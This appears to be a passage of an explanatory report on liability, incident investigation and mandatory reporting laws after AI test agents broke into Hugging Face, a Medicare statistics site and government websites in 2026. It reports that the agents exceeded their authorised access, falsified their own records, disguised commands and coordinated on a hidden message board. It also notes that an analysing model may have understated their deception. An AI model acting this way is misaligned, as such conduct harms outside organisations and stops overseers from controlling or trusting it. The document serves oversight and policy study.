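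An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor cannot treat its written reasoning as the guilty knowledge and has to prove what somebody at the company was thinking. The case is straightforward if an employee told the agent to break into a website, because the agent is then a tool. If nobody wanted the break-in, there is no obvious defendant. According to tbreak, Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who studied the German wiki, told Reuters that it seemed "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this".

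In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who had released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many computers. He had not meant to cause damage, but the court found it sufficient that he had intended the unauthorised access. By the same logic, a company that sent agents to break into one outside system could not excuse itself by saying that the agents did more harm than it expected. The case would help a prosecutor much less if the company's staff had intended no outside access at all.

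Warnings that staff ignored could change this. OpenAI staff had seen agents get onto the internet without permission in late May, and had found a message board in late June. Some American courts have combined what different employees knew to establish what a company knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but others have been reluctant to establish criminal intent this way. Knowing that agents are misusing an internal store is also quite different from knowing that they will break into another company.

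Even offences of reckless computer damage require some intent or knowledge. The American provision requires intentional access, and the British offence of recklessly impairing a computer requires a person who knows that the act is unauthorised.

It is also unclear whether every act was unauthorised. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, a Reuters story about agents posting messages on other people's websites, says the behaviour did not amount to hacking and resembled spam in some respects. The Census data was public, but the agents reached it with a login they had found online. The failed attempt on the Education Department is even harder to prosecute, because convicting someone of an attempt normally requires proof that they intended the crime.

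A civil claim for negligence fits these events better, because it requires a failure to take reasonable care rather than an intent to cause harm. The warnings in May and June would be evidence of carelessness even if they do not prove intent. A claimant would still have to prove a duty, a breach, causation and harm, and American courts often restrict negligence claims when the only loss is financial.

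## How investigators reconstruct what agents did

Anyone who wants to sue, prosecute or regulate a company over its agents' actions needs an account of events that does not come only from that company. On 26 August 2026, Wijk and colleagues published the fullest outside account of the July attack on Hugging Face. They had to reconstruct the sequence of events from millions of log entries in records that OpenAI controlled.

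### The terms of the inquiry

The three researchers agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at the company over three visits. METR took no fee. OpenAI gave the team computing credits worth about $400,000, which they used to run AI models to analyse the records.

The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether instances worked together, and whether the hacking test had contributed. OpenAI asked to include the last question.

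OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the researchers were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work. When OpenAI cut something, the two sides tried to agree on a description of what was missing. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cuts they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They published on the same day as OpenAI, without having seen its report.

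### Collecting messages and transcripts

On 20 July, OpenAI copied the part of its software store that the agents had used as their main message board. The copy held about 20 million files and folders. Agents had started their messages with the same two letters, so investigators could pick out about 1.2 million relevant entries. Most were fragments of larger files, because the board limited the length of each entry. After reassembling the fragments, investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

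A message records what one agent told others, but not why it did so or whether anyone acted on it, so the investigators also needed transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 80, then about 200 more that its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search was more likely to find agents that attacked than agents that read about the attack and stayed out, so the transcripts could make joining in look more common than it was.

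For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for every transcript from the test that mentioned the message board's location. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators could now match most messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

### Estimating what was missing

On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The investigators had already warned in a draft that they could be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back to study the larger set.

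They then repeated the test on 100 randomly chosen messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. The standard 95 per cent interval for the share of messages without a known author therefore runs from nearly zero to about 5.4 per cent. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their transcripts include the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity, slightly more than a sample of this size can establish by itself.

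Their coverage of the agents' actions is lower, at just over 90 per cent, because some transcripts end early and resets of the agents' computers erased parts of others. The sampling also cannot detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through the store, but agents also exchanged files on outside services.

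The larger set changed the findings. On its third visit, the team learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. The inquiry nearly ended after the second visit, in which case the published report would have left this out.

### Putting events in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To estimate these, the investigators looked for steps where an agent had seen the time, for example by checking its computer's clock. They assumed that the steps between two such readings were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:20 at step 140, they would estimate that step 110 happened at 14:05.

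They checked the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. Across about 139,000 checks, half the estimates were within 12 seconds of the true time and nine in ten were within about a minute. The worst estimate was off by roughly nine hours. These results make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and estimates are least reliable far from them. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were off by no more than a few minutes.

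The estimated times are accurate enough to follow the attack from hour to hour, but not always to establish which agent had an idea first. At least three agents appear to have falsified their records earlier than the agent whose method later spread through the board. They may have invented the method independently, or the estimates may be wrong.

### Using AI to read the records

Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read, so the team had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches across the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a human. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote summaries. The researchers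 checked what they could by hand. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these searches, so it is based on a model's classification rather than a human count.

The work depended on OpenAI's help. The company raised the team's reading limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens (OpenAI removed the true figure), twelve searches would take over 32 hours at the original limit and just over three at the final one. Filters against hacking content also hindered the team at first, as they had Hugging Face's staff in July, until OpenAI let the team use the model without them. A government team would want the higher limit and unfiltered access in place before an incident.

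One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol mistakenly left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, when one copy wrote about an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, it did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another copy review the case, and it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it.

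The model also took part in the attack, since about 5 per cent of the attackers ran on it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have caught any. They fear its summaries were too charitable about the agents' deceptions or made their teamwork look more impressive than it was.

Because of this possible bias, the finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from humans deserves less confidence. It reflects well on the agents and depends on the model failing to find examples. The finding that agents knew the attack was outside their task is more reliable, because it reflects badly on them and the investigators quote their reasoning directly.

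Wijk and colleagues say a similar inquiry without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Companies face the same difficulty every day. METR's president, Chris Painter, says humans often cannot supervise agents in detail because the agents act too quickly and do too much, which leaves AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

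Investigators could reduce the risk by having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis. That would help if the first model were loyal to copies of itself, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A better check would be to plant known examples of deception in the transcripts. If people inserted 50 such passages and the model found 35, they would know it was missing about three in ten. The July inquiry shows the need for such a check. An early search for deception missed all the falsified records, and a later one missed those of the agent that had founded the board.

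### Records that the agents may have altered

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, contain tool records that agents falsified. All the cases investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. More skilful falsification would be harder to detect, but Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely because they would expect to have seen some cases between the crude tests and a perfect forgery.

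The message board has a similar weakness. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by 19 July, and OpenAI made its copy the next day, so agents could have changed or deleted messages before then. The investigators saw agents try this earlier and fail, but had no transcripts from the final days. They judge that changes were unlikely because agents had little to gain.

These doubts affect exact counts and the details of particular exchanges more than the main story. Hugging Face kept its own logs, and the agents' access ended on 13 July according to both its account and the transcripts.

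### What the inquiry left out

OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. That period excluded the May message boards and the later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The inquiry's scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, so it offers little help with a negligence claim. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that the researchers did not determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour.

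OpenAI had withdrawn the main attacking model, so the investigators also could not rerun it under changed conditions to test the agents' stated reasons.

### The dispute over independence

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on homeland security, opened his own investigation in September. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, he complained about the "limited information" the company had let its "partner auditors" investigate, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. He also objected to the redactions and to the researchers' lack of access to the main model.

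Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI as writing that the only people known to have examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". On this argument, an inquiry is not independent if the company can decide whether it happens, even if the researchers are careful and honest.

Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point in a footnote. They write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They accept that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. However, they stand by their claims about the seven questions and say that OpenAI was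 very forthcoming when they asked for more data.

The report offers some evidence for their side, since it differs from OpenAI's account of the agents' main motive and criticizes the data OpenAI first supplied. The free credits are probably a smaller problem than access, because METR could have paid the $400,000 itself but could not have obtained the transcripts elsewhere. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations, and METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

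The researchers reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI controlled the dates, the evidence and the final cuts. Their account of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July is therefore much more reliable than any conclusion drawn from what they didn't say about OpenAI's conduct.

METR has since worked with Anthropic under varying terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own risk report. They say Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it made no redactions.

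Researchers saw far more internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that removal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make it "harder for others to check METR's work", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying the details could help other developers speed up.

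METR does not appear to have published its planned reviews of the incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Neither was in METR's list of updates as of 23 November 2026, though the list is incomplete and omits the August report on Hugging Face. The two METR reports on Anthropic described above cover other subjects.

### What a fuller inquiry would need

METR had published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the team agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first covers what happened, including whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The second covers why it happened, which training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The August inquiry dealt mainly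 with what happened.

METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower one to give the public basic facts sooner.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides an older framework that helps investigators decide what to look for. It divides causes into system factors, which come from how developers built and trained the agent; contextual factors, such as its task, tools and information; and cognitive errors in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The July attack has a possible cause of each type.

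| Type of cause | Possible example from July | Evidence that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System factor | Training that rewarded agents for seeking help from one another | Training records and runs of earlier versions of the model |
| Contextual factor | Impossible tasks and a shared software store | The test files and the store's settings and logs |
| Cognitive error | The false belief that a scorer would read the transcripts | Chains of thought and the instructions the agents received |

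Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of the harm, but in this framework they result from the other two kinds of cause. Telling the agents that nobody would check their transcripts might have prevented this attack, but it would not have removed a habit of seeking out other agents.

The framework is harder to apply to groups of agents. One agent's message becomes part of the next agent's context, so investigators have to repeat the analysis for each important agent and then link the results. The three categories also have no obvious place for management decisions, such as letting the test continue after staff found the message board in June. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, used in aviation, has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influences.

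Investigators first need to preserve evidence, because some of it disappears quickly. OpenAI erased the agents' earlier messages when it replaced the store in early July, before anyone knew how much those messages would matter. Ezell and colleagues want developers and organisations that use agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agents' tools for investigators who ask. Reporting to public databases of AI incidents is voluntary, and the databases usually lack sensitive material such as chains of thought. In light of what happened in July, the logs should also record exact times and be stored where the agents cannot reach them.

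Training history can reveal when a behaviour began. Investigators could search old training runs for notes to other agents and check whether the runs that contained them earned higher rewards. A stronger test, called ablation, is to retrain the model without part of its training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is expensive and can still miss a cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025, the company suspected that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. Removing one change at a time might not have revealed the combined effect.

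Reruns are harder for a group than for a single agent. If one agent in 10,000 starts a message board, investigators would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen once. They would need much less computing to give fresh copies of the model access to a saved copy of the board and count how many join in. That would test why agents follow others, but not why the first agent started the board.

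Investigators could search for similar incidents to see whether July was unusual. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already documented 44 cases of agents from the major developers deliberately acting against their users' intentions. If investigators classified such cases in the same way, they could see whether impossible tasks or shared storage were recurring causes.

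### Comparison with air-accident investigation

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body for AI incidents modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes.

| | NTSB investigation | Inquiry into the July attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Operators must preserve wreckage and records, and the agency can demand more | OpenAI supplied the records and added to them on request |
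| Independence | A public agency decides what to examine | The researchers and OpenAI agreed seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates |
| Publication | The agency decides what to publish, within limits set by law | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

Air-accident investigators also depend on companies for help. The NTSB lets airlines and manufacturers join an investigation as "parties" because they know the aircraft best. They supply experts and can propose conclusions, but they do not take part in the agency's analysis. An AI inquiry could likewise get help from a developer's staff without giving the developer control over the result. Wijk and colleagues got such help when they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

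Aviation investigations also protect confidential material. The NTSB does not release cockpit recordings, but it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. In the July inquiry, OpenAI limited how much raw reasoning the investigators could quote, so they had to paraphrase some passages. The important difference is that the NTSB decides what the public needs to see from the cockpit, while OpenAI made part of that decision in the July inquiry. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, argued that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed".

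The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about a month and a final one after a year or more. The August inquiry took four weeks from agreement to publication, which makes it comparable to a preliminary report, but nobody is required to follow it with a final one.

AI incidents are harder to investigate than air accidents in some ways and easier in others. A flight recorder stores its data where the crew cannot rewrite it, whereas agents falsified some of their own records in July. Air accidents also rarely go unnoticed, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until the company told them. However, investigators can run the same model many times if the developer preserves it, while nobody can fly a crashed aircraft again with the same crew.

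## Duties to report and powers to investigate

American law requires an airline to tell the NTSB about a crash immediately, whereas OpenAI could choose when to disclose the July attack on Hugging Face. Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents to a government, but most apply only to harm so severe that the July attack might not qualify. Few of the offices that receive these reports can demand evidence afterwards.

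### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

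- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
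- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. It can correct its report later. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

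New York's law, the RAISE Act, has the same four-part definition and a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

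Illinois passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, five days before agents broke into Hugging Face. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definition in Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* follows the same pattern as California's. Developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, lists the same penalties as those in New York's law.

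### European and federal rules

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The other already requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

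The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act's code of practice is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. It gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

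American cyber-incident rules mostly require the victim to report. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

| Rule | Deadline | Maximum penalty | In force |
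| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
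| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours | No fixed fine, but CISA can issue a subpoena | Only once CISA's final rule takes effect |
| SEC rule | 4 business days after judging the incident material | The SEC's usual penalties | Since December 2023 |

CISA missed the original deadline of October 2025 for its final rule and moved the target to May 2026.

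A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Whether the July attack would count

Nobody died in the July attack, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion, so the first three parts of the state definition do not apply. The remaining part covers deception of the developer, and some agents falsified parts of their own records or disguised their commands. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exemption for tests probably would not protect OpenAI.

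OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a nonexistent scorer and made little effort to hide from people. It could add that the falsified records were small trials, which hardly demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator might answer that agents willing to forge records while attacking another company do demonstrate a higher risk. The wording supports either reading, and no court appears to have interpreted it.

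An incident inside a company can still be reportable under all three state laws. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and none of the laws requires the model to be on sale. European law is less clear, because its duty falls on companies that put models on the EU market, and the main attacking model was unreleased. But some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and one of those agents ran code on a Hugging Face server. Under the code of practice, this looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. A company that had not signed the code could argue that the Act's own definition does not mention cyberattacks.

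The American cyber rules do not clearly cover the attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI were both privately held in July, so the SEC's rule did not apply, and a platform for sharing AI models probably does not count as critical infrastructure under CIRCIA.

Even the shortest reporting deadline in the AI laws would have changed little in July, because OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July and announced it the next day. A report in June would have been more useful. A 72-hour deadline starting when staff found the message board on 27 June would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. But a message board is not a critical safety incident under any of the state laws, and it had not yet caused any of the harms on the European list.

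### Several systems acting together

None of these definitions mentions coordination. The state laws refer to "a frontier model", which works when 700 agents are mostly copies of one model but is harder to apply when the agents come from different companies. Suppose agents from two developers together cause $1.2 billion in damage, with each developer's agents causing half. California's threshold applies to damage from a single incident to which a model "materially" contributed, so both developers would probably have to report. But each developer has only its own logs and might see a separate $600 million incident, which is below the threshold.

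An office that received both reports could notice the connection. California and New York require their offices to review what developers send, but not to look for links between reports from different companies. The EU's code of practice lists collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider when assessing a model's risks, but it does not make collusion a reason to report. The SEC's definition of an incident includes a series of related unauthorised events, and a similar phrase in the AI laws would let officials treat linked attacks as one incident.

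Mass refusal fits these definitions even less well. If every copy of a model stopped processing pension claims for a week, the developer would probably not have to report it in California, because the refusal would involve no deception, death or cyberattack. In Europe, the disruption would be reportable under these definitions only if it were both serious and irreversible. Ordinary outage rules might still cover it. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires many public bodies and utilities to report serious disruptions to their services whatever the cause, so the organisation using the model would make the report instead of the developer.

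### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

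The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test without the usual safeguards. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare site's server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the site held no such records.

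OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during its review of old test runs. About eight of the twelve weeks had passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. The company then waited 29 days to tell Australia. If it had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If California's 15-day limit had applied, Australia would have heard 14 days earlier than it did.

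None of the American state laws would have helped, even if they had all been in force. The breach fell far below their thresholds for harm. More importantly, the laws require developers to tell state officials and, in an emergency, a suitable authority, but generally not the victim.

Part of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline at six that evening, more than five days after the warning. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. One of the minister's staff had asked that afternoon whether the agency had contacted the institute, and was told it had not.

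Officials had rated the incident as low in impact, and the minister was briefed that it had no regulatory implications. Both judgments were reasonable given the data taken. But the usual scale for rating a data breach did not account for a foreign company's software entering a government server without anyone directing it to.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

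Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in California. A government taskforce is examining whether the breach was a crime. The government is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would support.

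Any such law needs to specify who receives the warning and when the company must send it. New York's act requires each large developer to give the state three named contacts who can answer officials' questions. A government also needs its own address for receiving warnings, monitored at night, and a list of the people whom the person on duty must wake.

### American inquiries and their powers

Calls for a federal investigation began within days of OpenAI's announcement. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argued on 30 July that the attack had shown that existing safety practices could not contain such systems. In August, House Democrats sent letters with a total of 51 signatures to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how the agents had escaped and who had been watching, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI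 and Anthropic*. Senator Hawley opened his own inquiry in September.

On 29 September, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published advice to Congress titled *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026). Toh wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. This task is broader than reconstructing one attack and would include the management decisions that Wijk and colleagues had to leave out.

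An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was also looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

| Body | Can it compel evidence? |
| --- | --- |
| Senate committees and subcommittees | Yes, by subpoena, though an inquiry that begins with a letter relies on cooperation at first |
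| House Democrats, as the minority in August | No, they could only ask |
| FTC | Yes, it can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand |
| State attorneys general | Yes, and Alabama's has already subpoenaed OpenAI |
| Federal criminal investigators | Yes, through a grand jury or a search warrant, if they suspect a crime |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 gives it no such power; it reviews what it receives |
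| European Commission | Yes, including access to the model itself |

The American bodies with the strongest powers are the FTC, which mainly looks for unfair or deceptive business practices, and prosecutors, who look for crimes. Neither has to publish an account of how an incident happened, and a company under investigation has good reason to speak only through its lawyers. The European Commission can test a model directly, which is closer to what METR has asked for, but only if European law covers the company.

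Arnold and Llerena's proposal for a body like the NTSB would fill this gap. To answer companies' objections, they suggest opening investigations only after clearly defined events and limiting them to the incident. As Common Dreams reports, they would also protect some confidential information by law and give one agency priority, so that a company does not face several investigations of the same event. Under a proposal in a separate Common Dreams opinion piece, companies would have a fixed time to report and would have to provide enough technical evidence for outsiders to reconstruct what happened. The proposal lists "coordinated deceptive behavior" as a major failure, so unlike the current laws, it would directly cover some kinds of joint action.

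The Stop Rogue AI Act, the bill that lawmakers mention most often, would create neither a duty to report nor a power to investigate. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and guidelines for organisations that deploy agents. Good standards might prevent some incidents, and a court could use them to judge whether a company had been careless, but they would not allow anyone to demand an agent's transcript.

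### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes report that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit notes that it is voluntary and no court could enforce it.

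If a company withheld a transcript from its auditor, the government could not use the accord to obtain it. The accord might still have an indirect legal effect, because the FTC could argue that a company that broke its promises had deceived its customers. The FTC has often made this argument against companies that broke public promises about privacy or security. Its case would depend on how specific each company's promises were.

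Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. A president can order existing agencies to share what they know, which could help because each agency tends to see only part of an incident. But the power to subpoena a private company normally comes from Congress. Unless Congress grants the Force that power, the Force will have to work through agencies that already have it or rely on what companies choose to provide. An intelligence chief is also an unusual choice to lead an inquiry whose findings the public needs to see.

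### The US–China channel

After a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

The channel would be most useful for early warnings. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry as they broke into the Medicare site, the ministry's staff would probably suspect American intelligence. The American government could use the channel to tell them that a test had gone wrong, which network addresses and accounts the agents were using, and when the company expected to stop them. Neither government would have to reveal how the model works.

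Governments have agreed before to contact each other about dangerous incidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use an existing nuclear communications link for questions about cyber incidents.

The Chinese side would have reason to doubt such a message, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. It would help if Washington included a detail that could be checked, such as the time at which the company would end the agents' runs. If the intrusion stopped then, this would show that the company controlled the agents, though not that the attack was unintended. Logs handed over later could provide better evidence that it was unintended.

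A government can only use the channel to share what it knows. In July, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until nine days after the break-in, so Washington could not have warned anyone before then. The channel therefore depends on domestic rules that require prompt reports to the government, but current rules would not require a report of something like the Medicare breach.

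### Whether mandatory reporting deters candour

All of these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a company that fears the consequences could protect itself by not looking for incidents. This is a serious worry because most incidents disclosed since July were found in searches that no reporting law required. Information Age reports that, in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic also searched its own transcripts voluntarily. New York's wording stops a company from delaying its formal conclusion once it has the facts, but it does not require anyone to look for them.

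Fines are unlikely to be the main deterrent in the United States. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 would pay for about two days of OpenAI's review. Lawsuits, lost contracts and bad publicity could cost much more, so the protection a report receives probably matters more than the size of the penalty. CIRCIA bars the use of a company's report as evidence in court, although the other side can still obtain the company's original records. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but does not bar their use as evidence.

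Secrecy can also keep other developers from checking their own records. CalMatters (2025) reports that California will share incident reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The public will get only an anonymous annual summary, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, which a confidential report to a state office would not have done. Governments can prefer secrecy too. Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the Medicare breach without the other's consent.

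Lowering the harm threshold could instead produce too many reports. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reports that researchers, OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If companies had to report all of them within 72 hours, an office with a small staff would probably miss the important ones. A threshold of 50 deaths, however, would have excluded every incident described here. A workable middle course would be to require reports of unauthorised access to somebody else's system. OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents, a number that officials could handle.

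Aviation handles the same tension with two systems. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots and controllers can describe their mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. An AI version could require companies to report break-ins like the one at Medicare to both the regulator and the victim, and let them report warning signs like the June message board confidentially.

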